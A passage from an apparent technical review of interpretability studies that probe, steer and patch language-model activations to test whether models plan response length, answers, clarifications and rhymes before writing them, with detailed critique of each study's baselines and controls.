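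Word counts are a weak way to represent a maths problem because they don't show how many steps a solution needs, which probably has a large effect on its length. As with later words, a probe on a second language model would be a fairer baseline. Merzouk and colleagues cite earlier work that predicted response lengths with a small separate model, but they didn't run one themselves. They argue that a linear probe can't compute its target from weak features. But a linear probe is a weighted sum, so it can add up many weak features, and this one has about 135,000 inputs.

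They tested the text features only on this model and dataset. On the other ordinary datasets, they compared the probe only with the constant guess, and its error was between 57% and 88% of the constant's. On GSM8K, the ratio was nearly the same for Llama (0.72) and a larger model, Qwen3-32B (0.71). These figures exclude responses that reached a cutoff of 1,024 tokens. For Llama, that removed under 1% of the responses on GSM8K but about a third on OpenThoughts, whose problems have long solutions.

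The probe seems to do best on two artificial datasets, where the model is prompted to count up from 0 to $n$ or down from $n$ to 0. When Llama counts down, the probe's error is 5 tokens, compared with 150 for the constant guess. But $n$ determines the length, so a formula based on $n$ would be almost exact. The training and evaluation sets also each contain one response for every $n$ from 0 to 300, so they share the same prompts.

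When Llama counts up, the probe's error is 30 tokens. The difference from counting down makes sense if the probe mostly picks up what the model is about to write. A countdown starts with $n$, so the activation at the end of the prompt has to encode that number, whereas counting up always starts with 0.

### Counting down from the first estimate

Merzouk and colleagues trained a second linear probe to predict, at every token of a response, how many tokens were left. For comparison, they took the estimate from the end of the prompt and subtracted one for each token written. This *countdown* baseline shows whether activations during the response add anything to the first estimate. The errors, in tokens, were:

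| Predictor | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, MMLU-Pro | Mistral, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant median | 70.2 | 172.5 | 91.7 |
| Countdown | 44.0 | 123.3 | 82.9 |
| Probe at every token | 36.6 | 123.6 | 66.9 |

Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the probe beat the countdown by more than a token in 13, came within a token of it in two, and did worse in five. The Llama probe's error on GSM8K ranged from 34.5 to 38.8 tokens between experiments, so one token is a small margin, but most of the 13 wins are larger than that variation.

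The probe beats the countdown, which shows that its estimate improves during the response. The text written so far could explain this, because a sentence that begins "So the total is" usually comes near the end of a solution. A baseline for this probe should take the question, the position and the latest words as input, but Merzouk and colleagues did not run one like this.

They did train two control probes on shuffled targets for Llama on GSM8K, in the spirit of Hewitt and Liang's control tasks:

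| Targets | Error in tokens |
|---|---|
| Real | 34.5 |
| Shuffled across the training batch | 66.5 |
| Shuffled within each response | 67.6 |
| None (constant median) | 70.2 |

Merzouk and colleagues explain that probes trained on shuffled targets beat the constant median because shuffling within a batch leaks some information about each response's average. A batch held eight responses, so roughly one in eight shuffled targets still came from the right response, and the probe could learn a little about which responses were long.

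The probe trained on targets shuffled within each response could learn the response's average remaining length, but not how much of the response had already been written. Its error was only 2.6 tokens lower than the constant baseline's. Nearly all of the real probe's advantage therefore depends on tracking progress through the response, which is different from predicting its length at the start.

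### Probes on other datasets

A probe that has learned only what is typical of one dataset should fail on another. Merzouk and colleagues tested their every-token probes on datasets they hadn't been trained on, and counted a success when the error was lower than that of always guessing the new dataset's own median:

| Trained on | Tested on | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | Other ordinary questions | 19 of 26 |
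| Ordinary questions | Counting | 10 of 18 |
| Counting | Ordinary questions | 0 of 22 |
| Counting | The other counting task | 2 of 6 |

Merzouk and colleagues suggest that a probe can rely on anything that varies with $n$ in the counting tasks, but on ordinary questions it has to find a direction that works for many kinds of prompt.

GSM8K was the hardest target, with successes in only two of six tests. For Llama, a probe trained on OpenThoughts had an error of 107.9 tokens on GSM8K, much worse than the 70.2 from predicting a constant. Because OpenThoughts responses are longer, the probe might overestimate every length on GSM8K but still rank the responses fairly well. Such an offset raises average error but doesn't affect correlation, so transfer results in the two studies aren't comparable. Reporting both measures would show whether a probe fails to rank the new responses or only gets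 their scale wrong.

A probe that transfers to other datasets hasn't merely memorised its training dataset, but it may still rely on text features. Longer and more complicated questions tend to get longer answers in any dataset, and neither study tested how well a text-only predictor transfers.

### The jump at "Wait"

Reasoning models sometimes write "Wait" and go back over their work. Merzouk and colleagues found 55 such tokens in 1,287 responses by Qwen3-4B to GSM8K questions. At these tokens, the probe's estimate of the remaining length rose by 73 tokens on average, while at matched positions in other responses it fell by 0.7.

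The jump at "Wait" could reflect either a representation of how much text remains or the word itself. The activation there encodes the word "Wait", which comes before long stretches of text in the training data, so a probe with a positive weight on the word would produce the same jump. Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge this, since they matched the comparison tokens by position and by the probe's error on the response, but not by word. Checking whether the jump is larger when more text follows, or retraining the probe without responses that contain "Wait", would help separate the two explanations.

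In the paper's printed example, the probe estimated 71 remaining tokens just before "Wait" and 277 at "Wait", when about 800 were still to come. The example was chosen as an illustration from among the responses with large errors, so it isn't typical. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model had fixed the length in advance and the probe could decode it.

### Steering the length

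The same probe gave Merzouk and colleagues a direction to add to Llama's activations while it answered GSM8K questions. At layer 24, the average response length changed steadily with the strength of the steering:

| Strength | −8 | −4 | 0 | +4 | +8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 155 | 213 | 227 | 240 | 283 |

At the other two layers Merzouk and colleagues tried, a strength of +4 had different effects. It made responses shorter at layer 8 and made 67% of them run to the cutoff at layer 16. They chose layer 24 and the range from −8 to +8 after seeing all the results. This is another case of selection over layers, though with over 1,300 questions the effect at layer 24 is too large to be noise. They didn't measure whether the answers were still correct. They also didn't steer with random directions, so it's possible that many directions at layer 24 change the length.

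Sheng and colleagues steered with a different vector, the average activation on hard problems minus the average on the easiest ones. Adding it lengthened the reasoning, and subtracting it shortened the reasoning and generally lowered accuracy. The steering worked by changing the score of the marker that ends the reasoning. This is good evidence that something related to difficulty influences length, but the model could do this without a target length, by deciding at each token whether to stop and being slower to stop on problems it represents as hard.

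Both experiments show that steering along a direction can change the response's length, but they don't show that the model relies on natural variation along that direction without steering. To test this, a researcher could replace only the activation's component along the probe's direction with its value from another question, and check whether the length changes by the number of tokens the probe predicts.

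### A forecast or a decision

The evidence indicates that a linear probe can decode a useful estimate of response length before the response begins. For Llama on GSM8K, that estimate is clearly better than one from simple text features. It may still be a forecast based on the kind of question, much as a teacher who has marked hundreds of exercises can guess how long a pupil's solution will be before the pupil has planned it.

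The ten sampled responses to each question all follow the same activation, but their lengths differ from their median by 30 to 35 tokens on average, about 15% of a typical response. The exact length therefore can't be fixed by the end of the prompt, though a rough length could be.

Merzouk and colleagues avoid the word "plan" for their results because they haven't shown that the model uses the estimate. This fits Hanna and Ameisen's argument that claims of planning need causal evidence, since otherwise the label applies too broadly. By that standard, the correlations Dong and colleagues report are evidence that responses are predictable, but they leave open whether the models planned them.

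## The final answer before the reasoning is written

Chat models often write out their reasoning before they give an answer. If a probe can predict the answer from activations that precede the reasoning, the model may have settled on it already. Researchers can also check this without a probe, by making the model answer straight away. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did both with five chat models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four yes-or-no tasks:

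- Anachronisms: does a sentence mix historical periods, for instance by putting an iPhone at Iwo Jima?
- Social Chemistry: is an action, such as keeping things clean, acceptable?
- Sports Understanding: is a sentence about sport plausible?
- Logical Deduction: does a statement about the order of some objects follow from the clues?

Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the probe used the activation at the colon. The label was the model's own final answer, after it had written its reasoning. At each layer, the researchers averaged the activations of the training questions that ended in "yes" and of those that ended in "no". They then scored a new activation $x$ by its angle to the difference:

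$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}, \qquad s = \cos(x, w).$$

This *difference-of-means* probe leaves little to tune, but it can miss a difference that a fitted probe would find, because it doesn't correct for correlations between dimensions. The two options appeared as A and B in random order, so the probe couldn't succeed by predicting a letter. With 500 training and 500 test questions per task, the results were:

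| Task | Accuracy without reasoning, average | Accuracy with reasoning, average | Probe AUC, range over models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 78.4% | 79.6% | 0.988–1.000 |
| Social Chemistry | 85.8% | 85.6% | 0.993–0.998 |
| Sports Understanding | 72.2% | 81.5% | 0.808–0.961 |
| Logical Deduction | 68.6% | 78.2% | 0.688–0.878 |

Difficulty is the obvious explanation for these differences, but it can mean that the model has to write out intermediate steps to answer a question, or that the probe can't extract a label, regardless of what information the model encodes. When the label is whether the model succeeds, a probe can score well just by detecting hard questions.

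Cox and colleagues report no text-only baseline, and a word like "iPhone" is a strong clue that a sentence contains an anachronism. But predicting the correct answer would not be enough to match the probe, because Qwen 2.5 1.5B was right on only 67% of the Anachronisms questions. If half of the sentences contain an anachronism, a predictor that always gave the correct answer would have an AUC of 0.67 to 0.80 for the model's answer, depending on how the errors are distributed. The probe's AUC was 0.988, so it also predicted most of the model's mistakes. A text-only predictor could do that only by learning which kinds of text this particular model gets wrong.

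The models sampled their reasoning at random after the colon, so the activation at the colon does not depend on which reasoning followed. An AUC near 1 therefore also means that differences in the sampled reasoning almost never changed the answer.

### When the model needs its reasoning

Cox and colleagues infer from the lower scores on Logical Deduction that the models work out those answers while writing. Across tasks, they note, the probes do worse where reasoning helps more. Sports Understanding fits this poorly, since reasoning helps almost as much there but the average AUC is 0.91, compared with 0.75 for Logical Deduction. Within Logical Deduction, the pattern is roughly reversed:

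| Model | Accuracy gained by reasoning, in points | Probe AUC | Answers that changed without the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | −0.2 | 0.688 | 2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 3.4 | 0.707 | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 10.8 | 0.690 | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.2 | 0.778 | 10% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24.2 | 0.878 | 20% |

For the last column, the researchers took 50 correct answers per model, replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, and let the model answer again. Gemma 2 2B has the lowest AUC in the table, but useful reasoning can't be why its answers were hard to predict, because the model gained nothing from reasoning and almost never changed its answer without it.

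A probe's AUC may be low because the answer is sampled, and no probe can predict the outcome of random sampling. Sampling each question several times would show how high the AUC could go. The model may also compute the answer at the tokens after the colon, or encode it in a form that the difference of means misses. A low AUC at one token is therefore weak evidence that the model reaches its answer by reasoning.

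The model's answer can still change even when a probe scores highly. The probes predicted the original Anachronisms answers almost perfectly, but 52–78% of those answers changed when the researchers replaced the reasoning with a version containing a mistake.

### Why a broken model flips half its answers

To test whether the probe's direction influences the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of it to the activation at every token after the prompt:

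$$\tilde x_t = x_t + \alpha w .$$

They intervened at the layer with the highest AUC, pushing the model towards "no" on questions it had correctly answered "yes", and towards "yes" on those it had correctly answered "no". They then counted how many answers flipped.

A flip on its own proves little, because a large enough push can wreck the model's reasoning. Suppose a wrecked model ignores the question and says "yes" with probability $q$. It flips a share $1-q$ of the original "yes" answers and a share $q$ of the "no" answers. With equal numbers of both, the overall flip rate is

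$$\tfrac12(1-q) + \tfrac12 q = \tfrac12 ,$$

whatever the value of $q$. Half of the answers flip even though the push had nothing to do with them.

For comparison, the researchers steered along random directions of the same length, perpendicular to $w$. The flip rate generally levelled off near 50%, as expected from this argument. Steering along the probe's direction flipped more answers than random steering in every combination of model and task. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, mainly because random steering affected them less.

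Because the random vector is as long as the steering vector, it is a fairer control than the random subspaces that Kumar and colleagues ablated, which contained very little of the activations' variance. It is still a lenient control, because a random direction may have little effect on later layers. Steering along the difference of means for an unrelated property, such as the topic of the question, would be a harder test.

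The result shows that the direction can influence the answer, but not that the answer was already set at the colon. The steering starts after the colon, so it never changes the activation the probe used. It also continues while the model writes its answer, and Cox and colleagues acknowledge that it may bias the wording of the answer directly. Patching only the activation at the colon would better test whether the answer was already set there.

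Cox and colleagues also had a language model judge the reasoning behind the flipped answers. In a random sample of 200 responses, 47 supported the new answer with a false premise, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball, and 40 gave true premises that didn't support it. They argue that choosing a suitable false premise requires intact reasoning. But in another 108, the premises were false and didn't support the answer, so damage to the model's reasoning probably explains many of the flips.

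In GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length, the probe's AUC on Anachronisms was above 0.9, but steering along the probe's direction flipped hardly any more answers than the control did. The answer was decodable, but there was no evidence that the model used that direction.

### Recall questions and multi-step questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked the answer through the whole chain of thought. They compared DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B on two multiple-choice benchmarks. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions that take several steps.

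Three methods predicted the final answer at each point in the reasoning. A probe used the model's activations up to that point. *Forced answering* cut the reasoning short and made the model choose an option. A second language model, the monitor, read the reasoning so far and judged which answer it would reach, without solving the question itself.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start, while the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started low and improved together. The researchers measured the mismatch as the average difference between the slopes of the accuracy curves:

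| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A value near zero means that both accuracies rose at the same pace, though one may have been consistently higher than the other.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning *performative* when the model already has a confident answer but keeps writing as if it were still deciding. The forced answers are the best evidence for this. The probe's early success on recall questions is weaker evidence, because another capable model could often predict R1's answer just by answering the question correctly. The probe was also trained only on MMLU-Redux, which could lower its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond. Forced answering needs no training and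 shows the same contrast between the two datasets.

How hard a question is also depends on the model answering it. The probe's accuracy on MMLU-Redux, averaged over the whole response, was 55% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1, 73% for a 32-billion one, and 88% for R1. All three models answered the same questions, so the wording alone can't explain the trend. Larger models probably recall more of the answers without working them out, though answers that are more often correct may also be easier to predict.

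A probe can be useful here even if it doesn't settle these questions. Stopping R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95% preserved 97% of its accuracy on MMLU-Redux and reduced token use by 68%.

### Labels that are easy or hard for the probe

The probe in *Reasoning Theater* isn't an ordinary linear probe. It learns how much weight to give each token and combines their activations, which makes a large difference for R1 on MMLU-Redux:

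| Probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weighted combination of tokens | 88.0% |
| Linear probe on one token | 31.9% |
| Weighted combination, random labels | 28.2% |

Always choosing one letter would score about 28%. The first two rows use the same model and label, so we can't infer from the linear probe's failure whether R1 had an answer. Boppana and colleagues suggest that no single token consistently holds the answer. The linear probe also had to work at any point in the reasoning, with training settings tuned for the other probe. The random-label result adds little, since memorised labels can't help on held-out questions.

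*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) reports the reverse case, in which a probe recovers a label that the model often fails to output. The test used 80 questions whose prompts contradict common sense, for instance by stipulating that smoking prevents lung cancer. In eight models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, a linear probe recovered the prompt-supported answer at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' yes-or-no answers were right only 35–53% of the time. About 48% of the correct answers were "yes", so class imbalance doesn't explain the gap.

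Ding and Zhang conclude that the models encode the causal answer but fail to express it. But the probe did almost as well on the smallest model as on the largest, which suggests the label takes little computation to extract. They compared questions with matched wording and concluded that surface cues can matter but don't account for the result. A text-only classifier trained on the same labels would show how much of the probe's 96.9% score depends on a language model.

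Their interventions had mixed results. Changing the activation along the probe's direction moved accuracy by at most 2.5 points. Copying in the whole late-layer activation from a matching common-sense question corrected 24 of 42 wrong answers in Qwen 2.5 7B. That is close to the half expected from guessing, but random activations corrected far fewer.

### Predicting success before the first word

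Other studies probe for whether the model's answer will be correct. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave 444 programming tasks to Qwen3-4B and labelled each by whether the model's first attempt passed the tests. About 40% passed. Di Cicco then used a logistic probe at the last prompt token to predict the outcome.

Longer task descriptions tend to be harder, so Di Cicco also removed prompt length from the activations. For each dimension $d$, a regression on the number of prompt tokens $n$ gives a prediction to subtract:

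$$\tilde h_d = h_d - (a_d + b_d\, n).$$

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Probe on the original activations | 0.881 |
| Probe after removing prompt length | 0.842 |
| Prompt length alone | 0.657 |

All three scores come from nested cross-validation. In each of 50 random splits, Di Cicco chose the probe's layer and penalty within the training part and scored the probe once on the test part, which avoids the bias from picking the best layer. The reported margin of ±0.008 covers variation between splits of the same 444 tasks. For a new set of tasks this size, a standard approximation gives a margin of about ±0.035.

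Prompt length clearly doesn't explain all of the probe's performance, but it is only a crude measure of difficulty. Di Cicco did not control for whether tasks were in the easy, medium or hard tier. Suppose the tiers were equally common and the model solved 80%, 30% and 10% of the tasks in them. A predictor using only the tier would then have an AUC of 0.82, almost as high as the probe's without prompt length. Responses were also limited to 1,024 tokens, so a probe could predict some failures by detecting which tasks need long programs.

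A probe that predicts correctness before the reasoning is written can't completely avoid measuring the question's difficulty. The same activation can precede both right and wrong responses to a question, so the probe can at best estimate the model's chance of success, which is how hard the question is for that model. A useful control therefore has to separate what makes a question hard for most models from what makes it hard for this one.

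Probes can also decode a problem's difficulty. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) found that a difficulty probe predicted the robustness of reasoning models' answers better than the problem's length or the model's familiarity with its text did. Steering along the probe's direction changed the probe's output but not the length of the reasoning, whereas Sheng and colleagues had lengthened reasoning with a similar vector.

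### A small model that never wrote the responses

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) includes a kind of control that most studies of planning lack. Llama 3.3 70B received 100 requests that conflict mildly with common values, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. It asked for clarification on 42 and answered the other 58. A logistic probe at the end of the prompt predicted whether it would ask or answer, with a balanced accuracy of 0.866 at the best layer.

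For the control, Jalal-Kamali trained the same kind of probe on Llama 3.2 1B, which had read the requests but not written the responses. It reached 0.72. Since chance is 0.5, the small model accounts for

$$\frac{0.72 - 0.5}{0.866 - 0.5} \approx 60\%$$

of the large model's improvement. The likely reason is that some requests are ambiguous, and any competent model represents that. The remaining 14 points could reflect the large model's own tendency to ask, but they could also come from a more detailed reading of the request. A control model of similar size from another developer would separate these better.

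Jalal-Kamali also removed the direction between the two group means from every layer. The number of clarifying questions fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 on one half of the requests and from 23 to 5 on the other. Removing a random direction instead left the counts at 19 and 23. Steering one way raised the rate from 40% to 86%, steering the other way lowered it to zero, and the responses stayed fluent, a pattern that general damage to the model would be unlikely to produce.

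The model therefore uses something along this direction. It could still be the request's ambiguity, which the small model also represents and which affects whether the large model asks for clarification.

### Two findings that shrank

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared probes with predictors that know only the question. Qwen3-1.7B answered 784 factual questions, getting 235 right and 402 wrong and refusing 147. The baselines used word counts, simple features such as the year mentioned, the subject area, and a label for expected difficulty. That label separated well-known facts, obscure facts and events after the model's training cutoff, on which the model was right 62%, 33% and 19% of the time. These are the accuracies:

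| What the probe predicts | Majority baseline | Best question-only baseline | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is right, all questions | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| The same, only facts from before the cutoff | 52.7% | 81.8% | 84.8% |
| The same, only obscure facts | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% |
| Refusal or wrong answer | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.4% |

The first two probes have similar accuracies, but one beats its majority baseline by 12 points and the other by 32. Most of that difference comes from the class proportions. Their leads over the question-only baseline are only 2.4 and 3.0 points, which is within the variation between test folds. Choosing the best of 29 layers also gave the probes a small advantage.

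The lead on refusals is larger because in the last layer the probe mostly detects the next word. Nearly all refusals begin with "As of my knowledge cutoff" or similar words, and the probe's direction points most strongly towards versions of the token "as". When Kazei pushed the activation in that direction, almost all the previously wrong answers began with a refusal phrase, but only about a third became actual refusals. Forcing the phrase into the text without changing the activation had the same effect.

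Question-only baselines don't always account for the effect. On two other sets of questions, balanced between right and wrong answers, the probe on Llama 3.2 3B beat them by 25 and 21 points, compared with 4 and 10 for Qwen3-1.7B. Leaving out refusals reduced Llama's leads only to 21 and 18. These baselines are simple, though, and using a probe on another language model as the baseline might account for more of the difference.

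Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, studied a more imbalanced decision, in which Qwen3-8B follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak. Speaking is the correct choice at about 13% of the points in the dataset. In one test of 400 points, the published error rates imply that it was correct at 38, so always staying silent would be right 90.5% of the time. With reasoning, Qwen was right only 73.5% of the time, but it spoke at 16 of those 38 points. Its balanced accuracy was therefore 59%, compared with 50% for constant silence.

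The researchers then probed for the model's decision, using AUC because of this imbalance. Many examples that called for speaking came from specially constructed scenarios, while many silent ones came from ordinary background talk. A probe on the mixed set could succeed by telling these sources apart. Within a single family of scenarios, the results were:

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Word features of the conversation | 0.631 |
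| Probe before the reasoning | 0.664 |
| Probe after the reasoning | 0.976 |

Before the reasoning begins, the probe's lead is smaller than the variation between splits. The AUC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three-quarters of the reasoning and rose only at the end. By then the model may have written its decision, so a text-only baseline for the final AUC score should include the reasoning. On complete conversations, the probe detected a modest signal before the reasoning, so the near-null result may apply only to the short reconstructed scenes.

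### Right and wrong answers to the same question

Once responses to the same problem begin to differ, researchers can control for difficulty by comparing the correct and incorrect ones. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) calculates an AUC within each problem with both, then averages over problems. A probe that detects only a problem's difficulty scores 0.5 on this measure.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used this comparison on models that pass their input through the same layers repeatedly. Across questions, probing activations from before the response stated an answer improved the prediction of correctness by only about 0.05 over features of the question. But in 73 pairs of one right and one wrong response to the same question, the probe ranked the right one higher 74% of the time, compared with 52% for a baseline that used question features and the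 model's token probabilities.

Timing is a possible reason. In a second set of 237 pairs, the wrong response usually committed to an answer earlier than the right one. The probe correctly ranked 76% of the pairs where this happened, but only 52% of the rest. It may have detected how close a response was to stating its answer rather than whether that answer would be right.

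## Rhyming couplets and the word that ends the line

In a rhyming couplet, the last word of the first line restricts the last word of the second. After "She felt a sudden sense of fright", a model has to end the next line with a word like "night" or "light", about eight tokens after the line begins. It could choose that word first and write the line to lead up to it, or it could choose a rhyme only when the line is nearly over.

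Rhyme makes these two possibilities unusually easy to test. Researchers know roughly where the rhyming word will come, can check it with a pronouncing dictionary, and can change the rhyme by changing one word of the prompt. But the prompt reveals the rhyme sound, so a probe can narrow down the final word using only information about the last word of the first line. The most informative experiments on rhyme therefore intervene on activations as well as probing them.

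### Features for "rabbit" at the line break

The best-known evidence for planned rhymes comes from a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by a team at Anthropic led by Jack Lindsey. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes the experiment in detail and tests how far its results extend to small open models. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The team used a cross-layer transcoder, a separately trained network that imitates the model's feed-forward modules with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line.

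The team then suppressed the "rabbit" feature, and the line ended in "a powerful habit" instead, so the words leading up to the rhyme changed as well. In another test, they suppressed the features for both words and added one for "green", at one token position at a time. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break. They also injected a feature for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time.

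These results support both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for planning, since the features influenced the later word and the text before it. But the team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Jacopin also points out that they didn't publish the steering strength or the probabilities without steering. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment because the model and the transcoder are proprietary.

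### Reading the last word from the newline

In *Where's the Plan?*, Nicole Ma and Nick Rui looked for planned rhymes in 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets, removed the second lines, and let each model write its own with greedy decoding. They then trained linear probes on 1,000 of the couplets to predict the last word the model wrote, and tested them on the other 200. Each probe used one layer and one position: the last word of the first line (the *rhyme word*), the newline after it, or a token in the second line.

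In the largest model of each family, probes at the rhyme word and the newline did much better than probes in the second line. If only distance mattered, the second-line probes would do better, because their tokens are closer to the word being predicted. So information about that word is easiest to read at the end of the first line, and is less accessible while the model writes the second.

Ma and Rui measured how much better the newline probe did than a probe one token later, at the layer where the gap was largest. In Gemma-3, the gap rose from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the intervals for the gap included zero in models of up to 8 billion parameters, but the gap was clearly positive in the largest models. Ma and Rui take this as a sign that the representation emerges with scale.

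Some of the smallest gaps may come from choosing the best layer. With 200 test couplets and 32 layers, two probes that each have a true accuracy of 30% could differ by nearly 0.10 at the layer where the gap is largest. That could account for much of the 0.11 gap in the smallest Gemma model, but not for the gap of 0.38.

A more serious problem is that the newline probe may only be learning which words tend to rhyme with which. If several training couplets have a first line ending in "night" and the model usually ends the second line with "light", the probe can learn that pairing and use it on the test couplets. It has ample capacity to do so because it scores every token in the vocabulary, which for Gemma-3-27B takes 1.4 billion weights, fitted to 1,000 examples. The obvious text-only baseline would predict the model's final word from the rhyme word alone, but Ma and Rui don't report one.

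Ma and Rui's probes at the rhyme word come close to providing a baseline for probes at the newline. They already did well in the earliest layers, where the activation contains little more than the word's identity. Their accuracy peaked early and then declined, which Ma and Rui attribute to the word's identity being present from the start. A newline probe would have to beat this early peak to show that the model had done more than pass on the rhyme word.

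### Eight tokens ahead in ordinary text

Ma and Rui ran a control to check whether probes can predict tokens that far ahead in any text. They took 1,200 passages from the Pile, a large collection of varied English text, and had the models continue them. They then trained probes to predict the token $k$ places ahead, for several values of $k$. The baseline was a unigram model, which uses only how often each token occurs in the continuations.

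Accuracy fell steadily as $k$ increased. At $k = 8$, the probes did no better than the unigram baseline at any layer of the three models tested. They did far better on the final word of a couplet, even though it comes on average eight tokens after the newline. Ma and Rui conclude that the models build this representation specifically for rhyming.

More training data can't explain the difference. The 200 test passages contained about 21,000 tokens to predict, or roughly 105 each. If the training passages were similar, the probes on ordinary text had about 100,000 training examples, compared with 1,000 for the couplets.

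The control rules out a general ability to read eight tokens ahead from one activation. But the last word of a couplet has to rhyme with a word the model has just read, so it is much easier to predict from the text than the eighth token of an ordinary continuation.

A probe on a second language model trained on the same couplets would be a fairer control, since that model could learn the same pairs of rhyme words.

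Ma and Rui suggest that the probes could succeed even if the model doesn't plan. At the newline, a model may attend strongly to the rhyme word and copy information about the rhyme into the activation there. A probe could then decode the rhyme even if the model never uses that copy. They also note that the couplets Claude wrote may have quirks that raise the probes' accuracy, and that their dictionary doesn't cover every valid rhyme. Improving the probe can't show whether the model uses the copy, so they turned to activation patching.

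### Replacing "fright" with "fear"

Patching compares two prompts that differ as little as possible. One of the five pairs that Ma and Rui used ends the first line with "fright" in one prompt and "fear" in the other. Both prompts also contain the opening of the second line, "and hoped that". The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the "fear" prompt and save the activation at one layer and one position, such as the newline.
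2. Run it on the "fright" prompt, but replace the activation at that layer and position with the saved one. Everything else in the prompt stays the same.
3. Let the model finish the line. With random sampling, repeat this 20 times.
4. Count how many lines end in a word that rhymes with "fear".

If the model gets the rhyme from the newline activation, replacing that activation should produce lines such as "and hoped that someone would appear". If it uses the rhyme word itself, the line should still rhyme with "fright", which remains in the prompt. Both prompts start the second line with the same words, so the patch can't change the rhyme by changing how that line begins.

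Ma and Rui repeated this at every layer. They also patched all layers at once, which stops the model from rebuilding the original activation at that position in a later layer. These are the shares of lines that took the other prompt's rhyme when they patched all layers, from 100 lines per cell:

| Model | Patch at the rhyme word | Patch at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
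| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B responds strongly to a patch at the newline. The 7% for Qwen3-14B is probably not a weak version of the same effect. The smallest Qwen3 model also scores 7% at the newline but only 1% at the rhyme word, which suggests that some lines match the other rhyme by chance.

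In Gemma-3-27B, patching the rhyme word works well in the early layers and stops working around layer 30, just as patching the newline starts to work. At layer 33, patching the newline redirects 63% of the lines (95% interval 48–78%). Ma and Rui call this shift a *handoff* because the information that controls the rhyme appears to move from one token to the next.

In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the probes also decoded the rhyme well from the activation at the newline, but replacing that activation had almost no effect. The information was decodable but apparently unused. A researcher with only the probe results would have expected all three models to behave alike.

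Hanna and Ameisen applied a similar check to the story characters that Dong and colleagues had probed for. They first reproduced the high probe scores for Llama-3-8B, then replaced the activation at the end of the prompt with one from a story that led to a different animal. They cite the experiment as evidence that a successful probe does not prove planning.

### Five prompt pairs and five attention heads

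The interval of 48–78% is wide because it is based on only five prompt pairs. Ma and Rui drew 20 lines for each pair, but lines from the same pair are not independent, so they resampled whole pairs to calculate the interval. Success rates for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%.

The near-zero results are also less certain than 100 lines might suggest, because there are only five pairs. If a model used the newline for a fifth of all couplets, there would be a 33% chance ($0.8^5$) that five randomly chosen pairs would all miss this. If none of the five shows an effect, the 95% upper limit on the share of couplets that would show one is 45%.

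A second method makes such bad luck a less likely explanation for the results in the three largest models. Ma and Rui steered at a single position, using the difference between the mean activations for two rhyme sounds. They used ten sounds and 1,000 training prompts. In Gemma-3-27B, steering at the newline produced the intended rhyme 85–95% of the time across layers 30 to 40. In the other two models, steering at the newline had no detectable effect, although steering at the rhyme word worked.

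Two further controls replaced the activation at the rhyme word, one with zeros and the other with an activation from an unrelated sentence about the weather. Neither produced the other prompt's rhyme, so general damage doesn't explain the patching results. This test is fairly easy to pass, because neither replacement contains that rhyme.

Ma and Rui then traced how information about the rhyme reaches the newline in Gemma-3-27B. They ranked the attention heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly each attends from the newline to the rhyme word. Three heads attend to it almost exclusively, with weights of 0.95 to 0.99. Patching any single head had no effect, and patching the top three had almost none, but patching the top five redirected 46% of the lines.

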